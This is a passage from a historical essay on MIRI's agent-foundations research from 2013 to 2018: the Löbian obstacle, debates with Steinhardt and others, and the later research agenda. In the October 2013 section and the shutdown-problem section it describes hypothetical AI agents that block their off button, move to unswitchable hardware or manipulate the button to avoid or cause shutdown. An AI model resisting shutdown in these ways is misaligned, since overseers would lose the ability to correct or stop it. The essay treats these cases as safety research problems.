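Steinhardt had the stronger argument. Quick results show that a question was neglected, but people neglect unimportant questions as well as those whose importance they have missed. The case for MIRI's mathematics therefore has to rest on the importance of the problems themselves.

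### How people manage without proofs

Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold probabilistic reflection as a possible way round the Löbian obstacle. People predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and Steinhardt had seen no reason to expect AI to be different.

Christiano replied that nobody yet had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people do reason this way, and some framework describes how, then that framework remains to be discovered. This is a good reason to find the problem interesting, but a weaker reason to think that AI developers need the answer because, as another commenter pointed out, an AI might extrapolate from experience in the same rough way that people do.

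Fallenstein, who by then studied models of human and animal behaviour at Bristol University, had already answered similar arguments in an interview, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but thought it too unreliable to guide self-modification. Fallenstein considered a working computer copy of Steinhardt's brain that tried to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with different values (or stop working), or to recognise the danger and refuse most of the changes. The only way Fallenstein knew to reach enough confidence was through formally verified proofs.

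Small risks add up over billions of changes, as in Yudkowsky's example of 1,000 modifications. That reasoning depends on every failure being permanent, but a cautious copy would keep backups and have them check its later versions.

Yudkowsky argued in October that checking works better for beliefs than for values. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which the parts of a system that still work correctly can detect. If a tenth of the system's utility function changes, no observation will reveal the error to the rest of the system. A backup with the old values might detect the change, but only if it could understand its more intelligent successor.

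Fallenstein then asked whether Steinhardt expected that some form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic, could avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt said this was essentially his view. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find such reasoning by accident. Neither had evidence that could settle the disagreement. The example of the copied brain shows that self-modification needs great reliability, but not that formal proof is the only way to get it.

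### A proof of safety for each change

Steinhardt's other example was program analysis. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Yet researchers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs.

He sketched how an AI could do the same. Suppose the AI is a C program in which one function chooses the actions. Before replacing that function, the AI has to prove that, from some time onwards, the new one will always give higher utility than the old one would have. This is hopeless for arbitrary functions, but the AI can choose a replacement that is easy to analyse. It could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that might occur. For a dam, the groups might be "low", "high" and "flooded". Because the list includes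 every possible move, the dam never floods if no sequence of listed moves leads to "flooded". More generally, the AI could require a proof of safety for every proposed change. It would then reject some safe changes that have no proof, but Steinhardt did not find this very restrictive.

Fallenstein answered that the work on tiling agents began with this last proposal. The difficulty was the soundness schema, the principle that whatever the AI proves is true. Steinhardt trusted his AI on that basis, but the AI cannot use the same reasoning to approve a successor that acts on proofs. MIRI's argument did not rely on Rice's theorem, and everyone involved knew that undecidable problems have solvable special cases.

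Steinhardt accepted that this simple argument fails, but he thought MIRI was developing a whole subfield of logic to rescue a naive strategy, when it could choose a less naive one and learn from existing work on similar problems. Fallenstein replied that existing methods examine a program in detail, for example by showing that a loop must end because a counter falls with every pass. Nobody can examine an AI's millionth descendant this way, because a far more intelligent predecessor will have designed it on principles the first AI does not understand. The first AI needs a general argument that each AI in the line builds only safe successors, and each successor needs the same argument.

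Fallenstein was right about the logic, since demanding proofs does not avoid the Löbian obstacle, and the obstacle is different from undecidability. Steinhardt's method could still work for an AI that builds only successors it can analyse in detail, but this means giving up the Vingean principle. The exchange did not establish how much improvement such an AI would have to forgo.

Another commenter imagined an AI that bakes cakes with a robotic arm inside a box, along with a puppy and a red button that kills the puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. The AI then gets permission to rewrite its own code, subject to the same veto. The commenter asked whether the module would stop it from replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

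The answer depends on what the module has to prove. If it only has to show that the new program behaves like the old one, it can prove that both routines sort every list the same way. If it has to prove that the new program will never press the button, even this harmless change can run into the Löbian obstacle, because the program's later actions depend on what its own safety module will approve. The first standard seems sensible for a sorting routine, but it can't be used for changes meant to make the AI choose different actions.

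Steinhardt's remaining complaint was that MIRI had not tested its abstract argument on concrete cases, and that every case he could think of from his own work suggested the opposite. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no real self-improving AI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody knew how to write one. That was a fair excuse, but the relevance of the toy models remained untested. Fallenstein also admitted that participants in the July workshop had struggled because they did not know Gaifman's earlier work well enough.

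### Agents that do not demand proofs

Readers of the tiling agents draft had raised the simpler objection that the obstacle affects only agents that act on proofs, which real AI systems probably will not do. One reader asked for a plausible self-modification that would cause trouble. A defender of the work suggested an offer of $10 in exchange for the agent's death. An agent has no good reason to refuse if it cannot conclude that its future decisions will turn out well.

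The defender conceded that real agents would not use logic so naively, but argued that switching to probabilities only softens the impossibility results. Nobody had yet described an agent that can reason about itself in general without the problem. This was true in 2013, and even the tiling theorem that Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025 needs severe restrictions. But the lack of a theorem is not evidence that a system will fail, since steam engines ran for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them.

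The reader then argued that since evolution had produced people who are not hindered by Löb's theorem, ordinary AI development would probably produce machines that aren't either. The defender replied that the same argument would have discouraged the first logicians, because people could already reason without formal systems. The reader answered that this missed the point, which was that AI developers would solve the problem themselves if their machines needed a solution to work.

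The defender then gave a better reason for the research. People might build powerful AI without understanding it, and theorists could try to reach that understanding sooner. Someone who had never heard of proof or probability might still build a deep belief net, a kind of neural network, by trial and error, but knowing about both would help them predict what a very powerful one would do. This argument does not depend on real AI systems using proofs. It supports studying how machines can reason about themselves, but gives no specific reason to study Löb's theorem.

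### Whether the work could wait

One commenter believed that people outside MIRI would take up AI safety of their own accord as AI came closer, just as someone else would have built the first search engines and online bookshops if their founders had not. The commenter also thought there was strong evidence that AI would not arrive within 20 years, a view that looks overconfident given the progress since then.

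Others asked how anyone would know that AI was close, and what would happen if the most advanced designs turned out to be incompatible with stable self-modification. The comparison with search engines is weak here because a competitor can try again after a search engine fails, while the first serious failure of a very powerful AI might leave no second chance. Someone from MIRI, who had not kept a list of names, added that interested people had already drifted away because they had no technical problems to work on.

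Another commenter took the indifference of experts in AI and automated proof as a sign that MIRI was wrong. Muehlhauser's experience makes this less convincing. In a conversation with Steinhardt that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Muehlhauser said that the AI researchers he met usually hadn't rejected the arguments after considering them. Some told him AI was 300 years away without having thought much about the evidence. Steinhardt thought it reasonable for researchers to concentrate on immediate problems, since people have a poor record of long-range prediction.

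### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three friendly critics to discuss MIRI's strategy. The critics were Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements the following January, along with a 62-page edited transcript.

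Their clearest agreement was about the Löbian obstacle. In the transcript, which Open Philanthropy also released, Yudkowsky said that it was "not a big obstacle to AI", and that a future theory might avoid it completely or somebody might find a simple solution. He considered it valuable because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say before that the obstacle was not a big one, but had taken him to mean that it was a small one every AI project would have to overcome. Once they had cleared this up, Steinhardt basically agreed. Part of the dispute had therefore been about a claim Yudkowsky did not make, although Fallenstein did expect a real self-improving AI to use something very like formal proofs.

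Steinhardt and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how much proof could contribute. Steinhardt thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI and that statistical methods could be very robust. Yudkowsky agreed that logic describes the outside world badly. He wanted an AI to reason about the world with probabilities and to use something like proof to make sure that changes to its own code preserve that reasoning. He distrusted statistical guarantees only when people applied them too broadly. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel, but he thought a superintelligent AI would face different conditions from those in which people tested its predecessor.

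His example was an AI that makes people happy because it has no other way to make them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it fills the universe with them. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI with such a brittle understanding of the world would fail long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. This reply is sound, since an AI can know what people want without pursuing it. But it does not help the case for proofs of stable self-modification, which would preserve a mistaken goal as reliably as a good one.

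Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn the right goal. He agreed that another of Yudkowsky's problems was a good one, at least in principle. The problem was to describe a self-modifying agent that has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off. Steinhardt first proposed a program that reads an input every thousand steps or so and stops if the input is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this is a property of the machine, not of the agent running on it. An agent that wants to build the highest possible stack of red blocks can build a higher one if it keeps running, so it will cover the off button with its hand or move to a machine without one. Steinhardt then agreed that there was a hard version of the problem, but thought researchers should solve several other problems first.

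Karnofsky wanted to leave the hardest problems until better AI tools could help with them. He put the chances of solving Friendly AI without such tools at basically zero, and wanted a large academic field to work on it instead of Yudkowsky's small team. Yudkowsky feared that AI would develop too fast for this. He could not see how everyone could learn to build a safe AI without somebody learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. Karnofsky's plan depends on tools that are both powerful enough to help and safe enough to trust, which assumes part of the solution. But his doubt about the small team was reasonable, as Muehlhauser acknowledged.

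Amodei thought the central question was transparency, meaning how easily people can see what an AI is doing internally and why. He and Steinhardt expected transparency to be fairly manageable for an AI that only answers questions. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, because AI researchers had always looked first for methods that worked and only afterwards for explanations. He said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, easy transparency would be the reason.

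In January Muehlhauser moved closer to Steinhardt's view. Both suspected that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a formal specification, was more likely to be useful than decision theory. Muehlhauser imagined an AI with a small, formally verified core for making decisions, surrounded by unverified parts for tasks such as vision. His model was seL4, a verified operating-system kernel on which people run unverified software. Steinhardt considered formal specification harder than verification, because researchers were already fairly good at proving that a program meets its requirements but not at writing requirements that match what people intuitively want. He also did not think it obvious that AI systems need proofs of safety.

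### Trained systems

At the October meeting, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt corrected him, saying that they were the hottest thing around. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on data, and they do not look for a proof before they act. They therefore do not face the Löbian obstacle in the form that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derived, and Steinhardt was right to doubt that logical methods would lead to capable AI.

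Such a system could still search for proofs about a successor, but first someone would have to state formally what it means for a network with billions of numerical weights to be safe, which is Steinhardt's specification problem. Such networks also lack the small, separate decision-making core that Muehlhauser had hoped to verify.

MIRI's broader worries have lasted better than its model of a proof-based agent. Developers did find methods that worked before they could explain them, and good behaviour in tests may not continue in new conditions. Neither worry depends on Löb's theorem. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach. One reader welcomed this in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agreeing that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. The reader concluded that AI development would have to slow down if safety research could not go faster.

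## What the workshops fixed for the following years, 2014 to 2018

MIRI kept working on the same kinds of problems despite its critics. In February 2014, a month after publishing its conversation with them, MIRI (2014) announced a May workshop on decision theory and tiling agents, open only to people who had attended before. Nine people took part. In June, MIRI (2014) released a report in which Yudkowsky summarised some of their work on agents that make a series of choices and maximise expected utility. Such agents are closer to Steinhardt's idea of a realistic AI than agents that wait for a proof before acting.

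This was the seventh workshop on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection", and the eighth did not take place until August 2016. In between, MIRI wrote up the 2013 topics as a research programme and began teaching it to newcomers.

### The research agenda

MIRI announced the programme on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out three requirements. The agent must reliably pursue the goals it has ("highly reliable agent designs"), those goals must be good for people ("value specification"), and the agent must let its programmers correct the mistakes they will inevitably make ("error-tolerant agent designs"). Reliability takes up the most space, with four topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection.

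A problem qualified if researchers could make progress on it at the time, few others were working on it, it mattered for safe systems in particular, and it was too risky to leave to an AI. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification crucial but left it out because many people already worked on it. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory and might help people build intelligent systems of any kind, which was close to Dai's worry in 2013. They answered that developers might reach superintelligence with methods they did not understand, and that anyone who wanted to judge those methods would need the theory. This explains why the theory might not appear without MIRI, but it does not show that publishing it is harmless.

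Vingean reflection had the longest history, since every workshop except September's had dealt with the Löbian obstacle or something close to it. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an AI general. Existing methods might be enough to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war will think of strategies nobody has listed in advance.

The topic of logical uncertainty came from the workshops of July, November and December 2013. Soares and Fallenstein expected almost all of a very intelligent agent's reasoning to involve it, including any attempt to predict the results of a plan.

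In decision theory, Soares and Fallenstein drew on the programs from April 2013 that cooperate by proof, and on Dai's updateless theory, the starting point for much of September's work. They asked what an agent should assume about a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it treats the copy's move as fixed, it will defect, although the two must act alike. The question is harder if the copy makes the same move only 98% of the time. With the payoffs used for FairBot, cooperating then earns 1.96 points on average and defecting 1.04, but only if the agent may treat the match as a consequence of its choice, and nobody had a general rule for when it may.

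No workshop focused on realistic world-models. A real agent is part of the world it predicts, so it should consider only worlds that contain its own program. Nobody knew how to describe the set of such worlds or decide which of them are simplest. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had expressed a similar idea in their naturalistic principle, but for this topic Soares and Fallenstein cited a LessWrong post that Bensinger published three days after the December 2013 workshop.

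Error tolerance and value specification did not come from the workshops. Yudkowsky had discussed off switches with Steinhardt in October 2013, and Armstrong, who worked on them, had attended two workshops that year on other subjects. In April 2013 MIRI had given human values as an example of a problem too confused for mathematics. By the end of 2014 parts of the problem had become more precise. For example, a system might learn from many scenes of happy people labelled "good". The labels fit "people are happy" and "human-shaped things look happy" equally well, so the system might build simple machines that imitate happiness. It should instead detect the ambiguity and ask.

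### Teaching it to others

Between May and August 2015, MIRI held six three-day introductory workshops. Each covered one topic from the agenda, and the participants discussed its open problems and began joint projects. According to the participant lists in MIRI's archive, Soares, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky attended all six. Forty other people attended one each, and 35 of them had not been to any of the first seven workshops, as many people as took part in all of 2013.

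In August 2016 MIRI (2016) published Soares's ratings of the progress made in 2015. The table compares them with the workshops on each topic.

| Agenda topic | Workshops, November 2012 to May 2014 | Introductory workshops, 2015 | Progress in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | None directly | 0 | Sizable |
| Decision theory | April and September 2013, May 2014 | 3 | Modest |
| Logical uncertainty | July, November and December 2013 | 2 | Sizable |
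| Vingean reflection | All except September 2013 | 1 | Modest |
| Error tolerance | None | 0 | Limited |
| Value specification | None | 0 | Limited |

The 2015 workshops therefore taught only topics that MIRI had already worked on in 2013. The ratings are the director's own, and most of the research took place outside the workshops, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether the workshops were effective. They do show that Vingean reflection was no longer the leading topic. Soares thought it had seen no major theoretical breakthrough since Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which he dated to late 2012, before any of the 2013 workshops. By that standard, the sound theories of December 2013 were not a major advance. MIRI made the topic a lower priority for 2016, partly because further progress seemed to depend on logical uncertainty and decision theory.

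The remaining work was largely practical. In April 2016 eight people met in Berkeley to study self-reference in type theory and in software that proves theorems. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar of Cambridge were already trying to build a form of self-trust into HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer. A reviewer noted that they had not yet tried it on a program that updates itself. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed and explained that HOL needed more development first. He wanted to encourage the people who write verification tools to make those tools work for systems that change, though he did not expect anyone to build a real AI out of such software.

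MIRI also paid for meetings it did not run. In May 2014, MIRI (2014) launched the MIRIx programme, offering to fund anything from an evening with friends, papers and snacks to a research workshop of several days. *Second MIRIxLosAngeles meeting*, from June 2014, describes plans to discuss how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements and to statements about its own probabilities, the subjects of the July 2013 and November 2012 workshops. MIRI eventually listed 15 local groups, from Canberra to Zagreb, and hoped to find people in them to invite to its main workshops or to hire. It had ended the programme by 2024. In May 2015, MIRI (2015) reported on an academic conference it had helped to organise at Cambridge University, where at least six talks dealt with the agenda's problems.

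### The computer the size of Jupiter

Yudkowsky had defended the tiling agents paper by comparing it to a description of perfect chess on an unlimited computer. *MIRI's Approach*, a July 2015 post, turned this reasoning into a rule for choosing problems. The rule was to ask what researchers still could not do if the task were far easier.

The post's example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. That much computing power is enough for some tasks. Suppose an unbreakable box shows pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. The computer can treat every program up to some length as a theory of how the box works, discard those that conflict with its observations, and give the answers that the remaining programs predict will score best. It needs only the predicted scores, so it doesn't have to understand what happens inside the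 programs.

The computer receives no outside score for diamond, so it has to find the carbon atoms and the bonds between them in its own model of the world. It also has to keep track of them when it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, however fast the computer. The example shows the method's main strength, which is separating a gap in understanding from a shortage of computing power. The comparison with chess supports the method less well, because chess has fixed rules. Claude Shannon therefore knew exactly what problem to solve when he described perfect chess in 1950, 46 years before a computer beat the world champion.

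Impossibility results helped narrow the search. After Sawin and Demski's July 2013 theorem, Soares and Fallenstein treated it as an open question which properties of a prior over mathematical statements are desirable and which are possible.

Much of this work took place on a new forum. The first post, *Welcome!*, listed the Löbian obstacle as one of the intended topics and explained that such research had never quite belonged on LessWrong. MIRI opened the forum to the public in March 2015 with *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*. Anyone could read it, but only invited members could post.

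Garrabrant described a workshop conjecture there about what would happen if an agent acted differently, and a reply soon gave a counterexample. The conjecture was roughly that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B is what would happen under A. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while any other action yields 5. PA is consistent, so action 1 would intuitively yield 10.

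Suppose, however, that the agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. PA can then argue as follows:

1. If the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it does, and also proves that the action pays 10.
2. PA therefore proves its own consistency, because the action pays 10 only if PA is consistent.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the action pays 0.

This is a short proof that action 1 yields 0, which is the wrong answer. Participants in the August 2015 workshop found a version of the conjecture that seemed to hold, and published it in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. According to an update at the top of the post, another counterexample refutes this version too.

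The preference for toy problems spread to subjects that the 2013 workshops had not covered. For error tolerance, Soares and Fallenstein proposed the "shutdown problem", which is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without making it want to cause or prevent the press. An agent that values shutting down less than carrying on gains by keeping people away from the button, while one that values it more gains by pressing the button itself. Making the two values equal removes both motives, but then the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Armstrong had proposed a method based on such indifference. In an email that Soares quoted in 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that the original version had completely failed but was still real progress, because it showed others where the difficulty lay.

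MIRI also kept publishing its own reports without waiting for journals. It released three on 16 December 2014, including Sawin and Demski's (MIRI 2014), and the agenda was also a technical report. The risks of this became clearer in 2016, when Open Philanthropy asked 12 anonymous reviewers to assess three recent papers. One reviewer found gaps in the central proof of a paper on learning from delayed feedback, and thought that the researchers should have used an existing framework. Taylor supplied the missing steps. Soares defended the unusual framework but conceded that the notation was stranger than it needed to be because the researchers were, in effect, not natives of the field. MIRI had received the same complaint about its presentation before 2013.

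### What the agenda left out

Another reviewer illustrated good research in the area with work on Q-learning, a popular way for a program to learn the value of its actions by trial and error. Q-learning tends to overestimate those values. A later version corrects the error, and it also improved the performance of systems based on neural networks. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI could add more elsewhere. He was again applying the agenda's test of neglect, which kept MIRI away from the methods that were producing the most capable systems. The agenda included research on learning human values, but MIRI had given it low priority in 2015.

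In May 2016 MIRI announced that Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch would shift most of their time, for at least a year, to research that assumed advanced AI would resemble current machine learning (MIRI 2016). Recent progress in deep learning had suggested that fairly simple methods could be very powerful, and MIRI expected the new work to make collaboration easier. One of the eight problems in the new research concerns a program that learns to recognise tanks from pictures in which all the tanks are under cloud and all the scenes without tanks are sunny. If the program is then shown a tank in sunshine, it should detect that its training does not settle the answer and ask a person.

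MIRI's *New paper* (2016) imagines a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. The robot could ask whether cats are food, or it could assume they aren't because they are so unlike its examples of food. Taylor et al. (2016) built the new programme around value specification and error tolerance, so about half of MIRI's research time now went to two subjects that had not come from the 2013 workshops. MIRI renamed the 2014 agenda "agent foundations" to distinguish it from the new programme.

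The workshops changed as well, and from August 2016 those for MIRI's own research no longer all followed the pattern of 2013. In May and June a colloquium series included four short workshops on broader subjects, such as transparency and preferences. The first Workshop on Machine Learning and AI Safety followed on 26–28 August. Its 11 participants discussed how to penalise side effects and how to make a system pursue a goal without trying too hard. Two weeks earlier, nine veterans had met for the eighth workshop on logic, probability and reflection, which concentrated on decision theory.

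The ninth and last workshop of that series took place on 11–13 November 2016, with 13 participants. One topic was which decision theories an agent would adopt if it started with another theory and could rewrite itself, a question that would have fitted into any of the 2013 workshops. Another topic, how an AI could explore safely, would not have fitted into them. Three more machine-learning workshops had taken place by April 2017, along with a weekend on agent foundations for newcomers. None of the workshops in MIRI's archive after May 2014 lasted longer than three days, so work on the subjects of 2013 continued after the week-long workshops had ended. The archive ends in July 2018 with a weekend for research interns from MIRI and UC Berkeley. That October, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, a site for alignment research of all kinds officially replaced the forum that MIRI had set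 up for its agenda.
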